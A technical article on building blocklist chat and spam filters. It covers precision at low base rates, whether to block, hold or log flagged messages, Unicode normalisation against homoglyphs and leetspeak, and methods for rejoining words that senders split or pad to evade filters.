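Because precision falls as forbidden messages become rarer, an operator still has to work out how many flags will be wrong in everyday use. Suppose 5,000 out of 1,000,000 messages are forbidden, and the filter has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 4,000 forbidden messages and misses 1,000. It also flags 1% of the 995,000 permitted messages, which is 9,950. Precision is therefore

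4,000 / (4,000 + 9,950) ≈ 29%.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms drop to 995 and precision rises to 80%. The table adds the same calculation for a quieter platform where only 1,000 messages in a million are forbidden:

| Forbidden messages | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,000 | 995 | 80% |
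| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |

Improving recall would raise precision much less. In the first row, a filter that caught all 5,000 forbidden messages would still have a precision of only 33%.

Distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 0.1% takes a large sample of permitted text. A filter with a 1% rate will pass fifty permitted messages without a false alarm about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to see no false alarms in about 3,000 randomly chosen permitted messages. That is too many to write by hand, so they have to come from real traffic.

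Precision depends on the share of messages that are hateful, so a figure from one test may not apply elsewhere. The AutoMod audit found an overall precision of 56%, but almost half of its test messages were hateful. On a stream where 0.5% of messages are hateful, the same recall of 22% and false positive rate of 16% would give a precision below 1%. AutoMod probably does better than that in practice, because one of the audit's collections consists of text written to fool hate-speech detectors, and ordinary chat should cause fewer false positives.

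### Blocking, holding or logging

The operator can have the filter block a flagged message, hold it for a person to review, or deliver it and make a note in a log. Blocking is quick and needs no staff, but every false alarm silences someone who did nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on precision and on how bad each mistake is. Let P be the precision, h the harm done when a forbidden message gets through, and c the harm done when the filter blocks a permitted one. Blocking flagged messages is better than letting them all through if

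Ph > (1 − P)c, or equivalently P > c / (c + h).

If the two harms are equal, precision has to exceed 50%, so the filter with 80% precision passes and the one with 29% fails. If a forbidden message does ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 9% and the filter with 29% precision passes too. A children's game and a forum for pharmacists could therefore reasonably use the same filter in different ways. Nobody can measure the two harms exactly, but a rough guess is often enough to tell which side of the threshold a filter is on.

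Holding a message for review lets a person correct false alarms before they do much damage, but it takes staff time and delays the message. At ten seconds a message, reviewing the 13,950 flags in the first row of the table would take almost 39 hours, and the 4,995 flags in the second would take about 14. If the million messages are one day's traffic, reviewing would take five full-time staff for the first filter and two for the second. Delay matters most in live chat, where an answer that arrives ten minutes late may be useless.

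Kaushik and colleagues accepted low precision for this reason when they searched their own collection for unsafe conversations. Their first screen, a language model, had a precision of 31% and a recall of 71% on a hand-labelled sample. They planned to check its flags by hand, so false alarms added work but didn't end up in their findings. The conversations it missed were a bigger problem because nobody would read them.

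Logging doesn't protect anyone from the message, but it is an easy way to test a new blocklist entry. The operator can run the entry for a week without blocking anything, read what it flagged, and work out its precision on real traffic. Logs also show who keeps trying. In the example of the filter that flags 80% of attempts, a persistent sender gets through on the fifth try on average, after being flagged four times. Kaushik and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages, and they suggest that Roblox reserve slower and more careful checks for such users. On Discord, a keyword rule can block a message and also send an alert to a private channel with details of who wrote it and where.

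The choice can differ by entry and by kind of match. An operator might block the exact word "viagra", hold messages that match only after the filter deletes the spaces, and log matches for a new entry until its precision is clear.

None of these actions applies to the 1,000 forbidden messages that the filter in the first row missed. They are among 986,050 unflagged messages, so someone reading a random sample of those would find about one forbidden message in every thousand.

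## Normalising characters before matching

A filter can recover many altered spellings by normalising the text before it searches. Suppose a spammer writes `Ｖ1ágrа` to get past a blocklist that contains `viagra`. The V is a wide letter made for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, the second character is the digit one, the first "a" has an accent and the last "а" is Cyrillic. There is also a zero-width space between the "g" and the "r". Of these seven code points, only those for "g" and "r" also occur in the blocklist entry. Six steps of normalisation repair the rest:

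| Step | Code points afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65334, 49, 225, 103, 8203, 114, 1072 | |
| Case folding | 65366, 49, 225, 103, 8203, 114, 1072 | wide "V" to wide "v" |
| NFKC | 118, 49, 225, 103, 8203, 114, 1072 | wide "v" to ordinary "v" |
| Removal of invisible characters | 118, 49, 225, 103, 114, 1072 | zero-width space deleted |
| Accent stripping | 118, 49, 97, 103, 114, 1072 | "á" to "a" |
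| Homoglyph folding | 118, 49, 97, 103, 114, 97 | Cyrillic "а" to Latin "a" |
| Leetspeak reversal | 118, 105, 97, 103, 114, 97 | "1" to "i" |

The last row is the sequence for `viagra`, so the filter flags the message.

### What each step changes

For most letters, case folding is the same as converting to lower case, but full folding can also replace one character with two, so German "Spaß" matches "SPASS". Java's ordinary case-insensitive comparison treats "ß" and "ss" as different, and Java's developers at OpenJDK have written a new comparison that uses full folding. The default folding rules don't suit every language. Turkish has an "i" with a dot and an "ı" without one, and the capital of the second is an ordinary "I". The draft *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of Diyarbakır, a city whose name contains both letters.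 In capitals the name ends in "KIR", which default folding turns into "kir", so it no longer matches the lower-case spelling.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, one of which is NFKC. NFKC merges the two ways of storing "é", as well as characters that Unicode treats as variants, such as wide letters, mathematical bold letters, superscripts, circled digits and the joined "ﬁ". To apply NFKC, a program breaks each character into its simplest equivalents, puts any accents in a fixed order, and then recombines letters and accents wherever a single code point exists for the pair.

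NFKC leaves "v1agra" unchanged because it never alters ASCII text, the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard. It also keeps the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a". It can change what a text means, and W3C gives the example of "8½" becoming "81/2". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, so the filter should normalise a temporary copy and deliver the original.

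The third step deletes invisible characters. Unicode marks many of them as ignorable by default, including the zero-width space and the variation selectors, which change how the preceding character is drawn. Deleting everything with this mark is safer than using a handmade list, which is likely to be incomplete. Unicode's toNFKC_CaseFold operation does the first three steps at once. None of these steps removes visible separators such as full stops and hyphens, which need different treatment.

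To strip accents, the program splits "á" into a plain "a" and a combining accent, and deletes the accent. Letters that Unicode can't split this way, such as Polish "ł" and Danish "ø", stay as they are. Stripping also merges words that differ only by an accent. In Spanish, "año" means year and "ano" means anus, so a filter that strips accents and blocks "ano" will also block "año".

For homoglyphs, the usual reference is Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It comes with a table of confusable characters that gives each one a prototype, the character or characters that represent its shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a", and "œ" has the two-letter prototype "oe". A program uses the table to compute a string's skeleton:

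1. Split accented characters into letters and accents.
2. Delete the ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Split any accented characters again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For text that includes a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, an extra first step puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. The skeleton keeps "V" distinct from "v" and "á" distinct from "a", so it doesn't replace case folding or accent stripping.

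It doesn't reverse leetspeak either, because a "4" doesn't look enough like an "a" to be in the table. Reversing leetspeak requires a separate table. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting abuse in game chat that uses a fixed table to replace "1" with "i", "3" with "e", "4" with "a", "5" with "s" and "7" with "t". Like the administrator's pattern, this table misses "v!agra". Spellings such as "vaigra" and "vagra" also get through, because no step in this sequence corrects the order of letters or adds missing ones.

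### Before the check, and on both sides

The filter has to normalise text before checking it. The Unicode Consortium describes how a security program can otherwise miss forbidden text in an alternative form, which the next program then treats as equivalent to the forbidden text. For example, a forum might check messages only when they arrive, then convert them to NFKC before storing them. If a spammer sends "viagra" in full-width letters, the filter passes it, and the forum then stores and displays the plain word.

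The blocklist needs the same normalisation as the text. If the filter strips accents from messages but not from its list, an entry for "café" can never match. Leetspeak reversal causes less obvious failures. Suppose a moderator blocks the betting site name "bet365". The game-chat table turns every mention into "bete6s", which the filter misses unless the blocklist entry has been changed in the same way.

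Normalising the list once and storing the result is quickest. This is safe for NFKC because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that a string containing only assigned characters will normalise the same way in later versions. The guarantee does not cover skeletons, so the operator has to recompute them whenever the software moves to a new Unicode version.

### The order of the steps

One step can produce characters that an earlier step should have changed. In the example, case folding could come first because the wide "V" has a lowercase form. If the spammer had used the mathematical bold "𝐕", which has no lowercase form in Unicode's case rules, case folding would have left it unchanged and NFKC would then have turned it into an ordinary capital. W3C therefore says that a program combining case folding with NFKC must do both twice.

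Capital homoglyphs are harder to handle. The Latin "B" and the Greek capital beta look the same, but their lowercase forms, "b" and "β", don't. If a spammer writes "BONUS" with a beta and the filter folds case first, the word becomes "βonus", which homoglyph folding no longer repairs. Folding homoglyphs first solves this, but the full Unicode table replaces a capital "I" with a small "l", so "VIAGRA" becomes "VlAGRA" and then, after case folding, "vlagra". The filter therefore misses the plain word in capitals, one of the three most common spellings in Hayes's spam collection.

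A smaller table avoids both problems if it maps capitals to capitals, so that a capital beta becomes "B" and a capital Greek iota becomes "I". The filter can fold case afterwards. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, also replaces homoglyphs first. Its program uses a table chosen for the purpose, then simplifies quotation marks, dashes and fractions, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and reduces repeated spaces to one.

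The full table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters. Paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* gives the example of the long "ſ" used in eighteenth-century printing. The Unicode table turns it into "f" because the two look alike, while NFKC correctly turns it into "s". The other thirty are styled versions of "I", "0" and "1". Running NFKC first avoids the conflict because it replaces all 31 characters before the table is applied. Otherwise, the table turns "teſt" into "teft".

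By removing the entries that NFKC makes unnecessary, paultendo cut a table of look-alike characters from some 6,565 entries to about 613. The shorter table is for checking usernames, and paultendo advises rejecting a name that contains a look-alike letter instead of converting the letter. A site that allows only Latin usernames can do that, but a chat filter that did so would reject most messages in Russian.

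The worked example used only homoglyph entries for characters outside ASCII. The full table would have changed the digit "1" to "l" before the last step could change it to "i", again producing "vlagra".

### Reading "1" as "i" or "l"

Neither reading of "1" is always right. The word "cialis" contains both letters, and a spammer can replace either of them. The options compare as follows:

| Rule for "1" | Catches "c1alis" | Catches "cia1is" | Merges "bail" and "ball" |
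|---|---|---|---|
| Always "i" | yes | no | no |
| Always "l" | no | yes | no |
| Try both | yes | yes | no |
| Treat "i", "l" and "1" as one letter | yes | yes | yes |

The game-chat system follows the first rule, and the Unicode table follows the second. A filter that tries both catches more, but every "1" doubles the number of candidates. "c1a1is" has four readings: "ciaiis", "cialis", "claiis" and "clalis". Ten 1s produce 1,024 readings and forty produce more than a trillion, so anyone could stall a filter that tries them all by pasting in a long row of 1s.

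A filter that treats "i", "1" and "l" as one letter needs only one candidate. It replaces every "i" and "1" with "l" in both the message and the blocklist, so "cialis" and all its variants become "clalls". But "bail" also becomes "ball", "mail" becomes "mall" and "fail" becomes "fall". If "ball" is on the blocklist, the filter will flag "bail", and a substring filter will also flag "bailiff". Before using such a rule, an operator can run a dictionary through it to see which ordinary words now match an entry.

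The Unicode skeleton merges characters in the same way. If one string is confusable with a second and the second with a third, the first and third count as confusable too. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this sometimes makes the test too inclusive, and says that measuring how similar each pair of characters is would take much more computation and more detailed data.

For a handful of leetspeak characters, the filter can save computation by comparing the message with each entry one position at a time and letting a "1" in the message match either "i" or "l" in the entry, without letting "i" match "l". A program can write this rule as a regular expression, replacing every "i" in the entry with `[i1]` and every "l" with `[l1]`. This gives the same result as trying both readings but doesn't require listing the candidates. A matcher based on edit distance can do the same by counting these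 substitutions as zero edits. "Ba1l" could still mean "bail" or "ball", and only the rest of the sentence can show which word the sender meant.

Ordinary numbers can also cause false alarms. If the filter reads "1" as "l", "0" as "o" and "7" as "t", order number 10770 becomes "lotto", a word spammers often use. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a normaliser for a Polish safety classifier that leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. This prevents the false match on the order number, but it also means missing words written entirely in digits.

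A model can also detect a disguised word without recovering the original. Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, trained a model on text in more than twenty languages to mark disguised words such as "v4ccin4tion". An operator who uses such a model doesn't have to decide which letter each digit stands for, but learns only that a word looks disguised, as many harmless usernames do.

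### Genuine text in other scripts

Normalisation also changes text that nobody has disguised. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists of three Cyrillic letters that look like the Latin word "cop". Homoglyph folding makes the two identical, so a filter that blocks "cop" will also flag Russian messages that mention litter. The Unicode Consortium warns that a search for words with a look-alike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic.

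Accent stripping can do more damage outside the Latin alphabet. Many vowels in Hindi are combining marks, so a program that deletes every combining mark also deletes those vowels. The program should delete only marks that follow a Latin letter, or whichever letters the operator has decided to simplify.

Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. W3C cites two Persian words, meaning "alone" and "bodies", that differ only by a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting. If the filter deletes it, an entry for one word will match the other. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs an invisible joiner to display correctly, which is another reason to deliver the original message rather than the normalised copy.

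An operator can limit the damage from homoglyph folding by applying it only to words that mix scripts. Unicode records which scripts each character belongs to, and a word is mixed if its characters have no script in common. "Pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters is mixed, so the filter folds it. The filter leaves "сор" alone because it is entirely Cyrillic. This method misses disguises written wholly in one script, such as the Unicode Consortium's example "ѕсоре", five Cyrillic letters that look like the English word "scope". The surrounding text may help, since a single Cyrillic word in an English sentence is more suspicious than the same word in a Russian one.

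Another remedy is to case-fold both the raw and the normalised text and flag a message if either version matches. Normalisation then can't hide anything that the raw check would have found. The raw check would catch "VIAGRA" even if a badly ordered normaliser had turned it into "vlagra", and it would catch "bet365" without any change to the entry.

Checking both the raw and the normalised text protects recall, but it can't remove a false alarm, because the second check can only add flags. To improve precision, the operator can treat the two kinds of match differently. Matches that appear only after normalisation can be held, like those that appear only after deleting spaces, so that a person can release "сор". The operator can also choose which checks apply to each entry. An entry for "ano" could apply only to the raw text, which leaves "año" alone, while "viagra" applies to both.

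### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser built at Meta to run in front of trained classifiers. It only manipulates strings and needs no training. It processed about 77 messages a second on one server processor. At that rate, a million messages would take under four hours.

The program handles three kinds of alteration. For characters inserted into a word, it removes the punctuation marks if there are enough of them and the word doesn't look like a web address, then joins the single letters that remain. For replaced characters, it uses tables to turn decorative and foreign letters into their keyboard equivalents. For masked words, it has a list of abusive terms that users often censor, each with a pattern that keeps the first and last letters and allows punctuation in between. If "viagra" were on that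 list, "v***ra" would match, but "v*****" would not.

The researchers tested the normaliser with five hate-speech classifiers, all already trained on messages people had written to fool such models. They used a program to alter *HateCheck* messages in several ways and scored each classifier with and without the normaliser. These are the results for the classifier with the most training data of this kind. The last two columns are recall estimates calculated from the published scores.

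| Alteration | Score without | Score with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.45 | 49.47 | 98% | 98% |
| Zero-width characters | 0.58 | 49.47 | 1% | 98% |
| Decorative fonts | 21.95 | 49.38 | 28% | 98% |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 40.06 | 49.45 | 67% | 98% |
| Leetspeak | 47.09 | 47.05 | 89% | 89% |
| Typing errors | 45.88 | 45.75 | 85% | 84% |

The largest gain, 48.89 points, was for zero-width characters. The scores look low, but the maximum was probably 50. The test used 2,563 messages, which matches the hateful share of *HateCheck*, so it seems to have contained no harmless ones. A common measure called macro F1 combines precision and recall into one figure for each class, here hateful and harmless, and averages the two. With no harmless messages to find, that class scores zero. If the classifier's recall on the hateful ones is r, its overall score is

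100 × r / (1 + r),

which can't exceed 50. On this reading, the normaliser raised recall from almost nothing to 98%, a much larger improvement than 48.89 points suggests.

The normaliser did nothing for leetspeak or typing errors. Bitton and colleagues say that it supports letters replaced with similar keyboard characters, but in their own sample output "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" comes out unchanged. The classifier recognised most of the leetspeak in *HateCheck* anyway. On a second test set, from a project called *Learning from the Worst*, leetspeak reduced the same classifier's score from 80.27 to 56.17, and the normaliser raised it only to 56.19. On unaltered messages from that set, the normaliser changed none of the five classifiers' scores by more than a quarter of a point, so it did little harm to ordinary English. Bitton and colleagues didn't test any other language.

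The researchers then asked a red team, security staff who attack their own company's systems to test them, to write disguised hate speech. In the first half of the session, the participants used tricks they had seen online. In the second half, the researchers gave them the normaliser's code and told them to get past it. On the resulting 98 messages, the average score of the five classifiers rose from 39.52 to 41.32.

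Each of the ten scores behind these averages fits the formula above and corresponds to a whole number of messages out of 98. On average, the classifiers caught 64.6 of the 98 messages without the normaliser and 69.4 with it, a gain of about five. Bitton and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many messages that used leetspeak or typing errors, which the normaliser didn't repair. Participants also repeated letters and replaced words with emoji. People who could read the code had little reason to use zero-width characters, since they could see that the normaliser would delete them.

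This makes the red-team result a better guide than the *HateCheck* figures to how well the program would work against determined senders, although 98 messages from one session is a small sample. The paper describes the gains as sufficient even against opponents who adapt, but five messages out of 98 is weak support for that claim. The program may still have been worth running, since it counters some of the easiest disguises and Bitton and colleagues could add a function for a new one without retraining the classifier.

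### Tests from 2026

Some figures are now available to inform the choice between a short homoglyph table and the full Unicode one. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered thousands of English documents and tested whether normalisation restored the accuracy of nine programs that detect AI-written text. Their normaliser deleted zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. It exactly restored 97% of the documents altered with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed some of the original characters.

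Homoglyphs were harder to undo. The short table replaced 61.8% of the substituted characters, and the full Unicode table replaced 98.0%. But on one of the two collections, the full table also changed 15% of unaltered documents and raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors, while the short table changed 3% and raised false alarms for none. One cause was that the full table turned capital "I" into lowercase "l".

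Shill and Nandi's detectors score a whole document, so a few unrepaired letters matter less to them than to a literal-string filter. The short table restored only 31% of the documents with homoglyphs exactly, because it lacked the Cyrillic capital "І". The full table's coverage is therefore more useful to a blocklist than to the detectors. Some of its false alarms also matter less to a blocklist, since rewriting a permitted document does no harm unless the result contains a listed word. A reasonable compromise is to start from the full table, remove its ASCII entries, and map every look-alike of "I" to "I".

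*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalising messages before classifying them helped, but that normalising the training examples as well was a mistake, because it removed the disguised text the classifier could learn from. It therefore trains the classifier on raw text and normalises only the messages to be classified.

Górski and colleagues tested leetspeak reversal, which Meta's program lacked in practice. They altered 520 Polish prompts and counted how many of their classifier's decisions changed from the clean versions. Homoglyphs changed 5.5% of decisions without the normaliser and none with it. Leetspeak changed 7.1% without it and 2.4% with it, so reversal prevented about two-thirds of the changes. Removing the Polish accents changed 2.6% with or without the normaliser, because the researchers chose not to restore them. A word without its accents may have several possible originals.

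They caution that the normaliser reversed alterations they had made themselves, some of which were also in the classifier's training data. A sender who chose other substitutions would probably evade detection more often. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't measure how often leetspeak reversal turns a price, a model number or a player's name into a forbidden word.

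## Rejoining words that were split or padded

A whole-word filter usually splits text at spaces and punctuation. If a spammer writes "v i a g r a", the filter gets six one-letter tokens, none of which is on the blocklist. Substring matching also misses the word. Normalisation doesn't rejoin the letters because it removes only invisible separators, since ordinary text needs the visible ones.

Split words are also a problem for trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues took English spam messages that one classifier had caught and inserted a space inside the words most indicative of spam. The classifier then missed 87% of the messages. It missed 29% when they inserted a punctuation mark instead.

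### Four simple repairs

The most cautious repair joins runs of single letters, so "v i a g r a" becomes "viagra" and the rest of the message stays the same. Such runs are rare in ordinary English, but a biology student who writes "the codon C A T" will trigger a filter that blocks `cat`. The repair can also join a neighbouring one-letter word to the run, so "Get a v i a g r a discount" becomes "Get aviagra discount", which a whole-word search misses. The filter should therefore search for substrings, but only inside the joined run. This repair does not rejoin "via gra", because its pieces are longer than one letter.

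Deleting punctuation inside words turns both "v.i.a.g.r.a" and "via-gra" into "viagra". It also turns "he'll" into "hell", so a school that blocks mild swearing would flag "He'll be late". Leaving all apostrophes in place would let "vi'agra" through, so it is safer to give the filter a list of contractions to skip.

A pattern can allow for separators without changing the text. This one accepts up to two in each gap between letters:

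`\bv[\W_]{0,2}i[\W_]{0,2}a[\W_]{0,2}g[\W_]{0,2}r[\W_]{0,2}a\b`

Here `\W` means any character except a letter, digit or underscore, the brackets add the underscore back, and `{0,2}` means zero to two of these characters. This line covers the 161,050 spellings with separators, which would have been too many for a blocklist.

The crudest method deletes all spaces and punctuation, then searches for substrings. It catches a blocked word however many separators the sender inserts, but it also creates false matches across word boundaries. For example, "read his pamphlet" becomes "readhispamphlet", which contains "spam".

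The table compares the four repairs on a blocklist of `viagra`, `spam`, `hell` and `cat`:

| Message | Forbidden? | Join single letters | Delete punctuation inside words | Allow short gaps | Delete all separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy v i a g r a | yes | flag | pass | flag | flag |
| Buy v.i.a.g.r.a | yes | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| Buy via gra | yes | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| The codon C A T | no | flag | pass | flag | flag |
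| He'll be late | no | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| Read his pamphlet | no | pass | pass | pass | flag |

Deleting all separators is much riskier for short entries than for long ones. If letters were random, a million messages of forty letters each would contain about 81 accidental copies of any given four-letter word. For a six-letter word, the chance of finding even one copy would be about one in nine. English isn't random, so the real numbers will differ, but an operator using this repair should start with the longest entries.

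### How wide a gap to allow

If the gaps between letters can hold any number of characters of any kind, `viagra` matches "vicar general", as Hayes noted in American Scientist. A limit of two characters per gap would exclude this match, because "ene" separates the "g" from the "r", but even a limit of one would let `spam` match "spasm". Allowing only separators in the gaps prevents both matches, whatever the limit.

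The limit is still useful because allowing long gaps would join letters across sentences, list items and table columns, but it shouldn't be too low. Huertas-García and colleagues cite a report that people who disguise keywords usually put punctuation between all the letters, and give the example "C.O.V.I.D.-1.9". A limit of one would miss this because there are two separators between the "D" and the "1". A sender can evade a limit of two by typing three spaces each time, but an operator who finds such spellings in the logs can raise the limit to three. A reasonable rule is to keep gaps short and allow only separators in them.

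The pattern also needs a `\b` at each end. Otherwise, it would match "via Granada", and the same kind of pattern for `spam` would match "his pamphlet". However, the `\b`s also make it miss "xv.i.a.g.r.a", where the sender has attached an extra letter.

An example in Arch Linux's copy of the manual for SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, allows any number of separators between the letters of "viagra". The rules in SpamAssassin's *ReplaceTags configuration* limit each gap to one, two or three characters, depending on the word, and some allow none. For "viagra", the limit is two in the subject line and none in the body of the message. These gaps use `\W`, which doesn't match underscores, so "v_i_a_g_r_a" gets past them. The "viagra" rules match only disguised spellings, so a patient's email about a prescription doesn't trigger them if the word is spelled correctly.

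Short gaps can still cause false alarms if the pattern also accepts many substitute letters. In SpamAssassin's subject-line pattern for "viagra", "l" can stand for "i" and "o" for "a", so it matches the subject "Vlog roundup", with the space as one of its gaps. The developers have excluded some innocent words by hand, such as "vollum", a surname, and "volturno", a river in Italy, in the rule for "valium". SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules, so one false match won't necessarily send a message to the junk folder, a safeguard missing from filters that block on a single match.

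### The Alternating Characters Defense

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, describe a repair for words with a separator after every letter. They wanted to detect Facebook posts that beg for likes, comments or shares, which people disguise so that Facebook won't demote them. Their Alternating Characters Defense has two steps:

1. Join neighbouring one-character fragments throughout the post, so "l i k e" becomes "like".
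2. Cut the post at spaces, look for words in which a repeated symbol alternates with the letters, as in "t-e-x-t", and delete the symbol.

The program rejoins a word only if the symbol appears at least twice, so it leaves "he'll" alone but also misses "via-gra". An abbreviation such as "C.A.T." can still turn into an ordinary word.

For the second step, the paper describes a check that at least half of a word's characters are neither letters nor digits. Taken literally, this would exclude "t-e-x-t", which has three hyphens and four letters. Anyone copying this step would do better to check that every second character is the same symbol.

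To test the defence, the researchers altered every word of three or more letters in their test posts, picking at random from ten kinds of alteration. The Alternating Characters Defense covers three of the ten, and a table of look-alike characters covers two more. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unwanted post above a random ordinary one. Random guessing would give 0.5. FastText and BERT, the systems in the table below, turn text into numbers that a classifier can use.

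| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Altered posts with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, 10,000 training posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, 5,000 training posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |

The two defences recovered about three-quarters of the loss for the larger FastText classifier, but only a little over a third for BERT. They barely changed the results on unaltered posts. Bhalerao and colleagues didn't test the defences separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from rejoining letters. The figures also can't be used to estimate a blocklist's recall, because a blocklist can't use the rest of the post when one word stays broken.

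Neither defence removes a space inserted at a random point in a word, as in "lik e". The researchers left such splits to the classifier, but a literal-string filter has to repair them itself.

### Putting the spaces back

Word segmentation deletes all the spaces and then works out where they belong. A string of n letters has n − 1 places where a space could go, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide it, or 16,384 for the fifteen letters of "readhispamphlet". A program can avoid trying them all by working from left to right, storing the best division of the first letter, the first two letters and so on, and building each result from the earlier ones.

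To choose the best division, the program needs to know how common each word is. *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* (2012) explains that a dictionary isn't enough, because it may lack strings such as "bbc" and doesn't show which words are common. In the simplest method, the program multiplies the frequencies of the words in each division and picks the division with the highest product. "Read his pamphlet" beats "read hi spam phlet" because "phlet" isn't a word, so the filter no longer finds "spam".

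The same method rejoins "via gra". Suppose a million words of ordinary text contain "viagra" 5 times, "via" 200 times and "gra" once. The scores are

- "viagra": 5/1,000,000 = 5 × 10^−6
- "via gra": 200/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 × 10^−10

The single word scores higher by a factor of 25,000. But the program may split a new brand name on the blocklist if the name isn't in the frequency table. The operator should therefore add every blocklist entry to the table with an estimated frequency.

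A word split into two ordinary words is harder to rejoin correctly. If "password" occurs 50 times in a million words, "pass" 100 times and "word" 200 times, a program that multiplies word frequencies will rate the single word 2,500 times as likely as the pair. It will then join the two even in "Please pass word to the team". Counts of two-word phrases help somewhat. WordSegment's *Python Word Segmentation* describes a free program that uses the 250,000 most common phrases along with 333,000 single words. But "pass word" can be a disguise in one message and ordinary English in another, and only the surrounding text can show which it is.

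Throwing away the existing spaces can also do more harm than good. Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, took 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and added spelling mistakes and a few misplaced spaces. They then counted the sentences in which every space was correct:

| Repair | Sentences with correct spacing |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| WordSegment | 32.0% |
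| The researchers' word-frequency program | 68.6% |
| Their best neural network, which uses the existing spaces | 98.3% |

The neural network needs strong evidence before it changes a space. Roughly speaking, it deletes one only if

log p(joined) − log p(separate) > P,

where the two probabilities are its estimates for the text without and with the space, and P is a penalty that the researchers tuned. With natural logarithms and a penalty of 3, joining has to be about twenty times as likely as leaving the space.

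These figures may make segmentation look worse than it would be in a filter, since one misplaced space counts against the whole sentence, and most misplaced spaces don't create or hide a listed word. But the errors were random, and a spammer can choose the most confusing place for a space. Misspellings also make the task harder. Models that Bast and colleagues trained only on clean text tended to split "unwnted" into "unw nted" and to turn "s well", a typo for "as well", into "swell".

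Slow processing used to be a serious obstacle. The 2020 network needed 2.6 seconds per kilobyte on a graphics processor, or about 36 hours for a million messages of fifty characters. *Fast Whitespace Correction with Encoder-Only Transformers* (Bast, Hertel and Walter, 2023) reports more than 200 kilobytes a second for a newer tool, which would process the same messages in about four minutes.

A misplaced space may be an innocent typing error. Bast and colleagues cite a 1992 finding that 15% of misspellings involve missing or extra spaces. Holding a message for review therefore makes more sense than blocking it when it contains a split such as "pass word".

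### Repeated letters

Senders can also pad a word by repeating its letters, as in "viiaggra". Reducing every run of the same letter to one restores the word, but it also misspells words that should have double letters. The documentation for Obscenity, an open-source profanity filter, gives the example of "book", which becomes "bok" and no longer matches an entry for `book`.

Collapsing the blocklist in the same way restores the match but merges different words. If `weed` is on the list, it becomes "wed", and the filter flags wedding announcements. Obscenity instead lets the operator limit how many times each letter can appear in a row. With a limit of two for "o", "book" stays intact and "boooook" becomes "book". But the limit applies to every word, so allowing "ll" for `pills` stops "ciallis" from matching `cialis`.

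A pattern avoids this conflict because it can set a minimum count for each letter of each entry. For `weed`, the pattern `w+e{2,}d+` requires at least two "e"s, so it matches "weeeed" but not "wed". The equivalent for `viagra` is `v+i+a+g+r+a+`. Some false alarms remain and need exceptions. For example, `c+o+p+` matches "coop" as well as "cop". SpamAssassin's rules also cap the repetition, usually at two or three copies of each letter.

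Obscenity's documentation recommends collapsing repeated letters last, because the other changes can create new repeats. For example, reversing the leetspeak in "vi1agra" produces "viiagra", which has a double "i".

### Phrases spread over several messages

Roblox users often got past the chat filter by spreading a phrase over several messages. To catch this, a filter has to remember what each user wrote recently. If it deletes separators and the longest entry has k letters, it needs only the last k − 1 letters of the user's earlier text. For `password`, that is seven:

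| New message | Text searched | Result | Letters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| my pass | mypass | pass | mypass |
| wo | mypasswo | pass | ypasswo |
| rd is new | ypasswordisnew | flag | ypasswo |

If the filter blocks the last message, it should keep only the letters that other people saw, as in the table. Otherwise the user could send "rd" again and complete the word. It also needs a separate window for each user, or someone else's "ok" between two pieces would prevent the match.

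Joining messages creates false alarms. If someone writes "I missed the bus" and then "Pam is driving me", the joined text contains "spam". A bounded-gap pattern that treats the break between messages as a separator avoids this match, because the "s" in "bus" doesn't start a word. It would still find "password" if someone wrote "I'll pass" and then "Word is he quit". These false alarms are likely in chat, where people often send a sentence in pieces.

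Keeping each user's most recent characters takes little memory. With up to two separators in each gap, `password` can stretch over 22 characters, and storing that many for each of a million users takes at most 88 megabytes. Kaushik and colleagues recommend checking a window of conversation but warn that the computation could be unsustainable with millions of users. That concern applies much less to a pattern that rereads 22 characters than to a language model that has to reread a long conversation.

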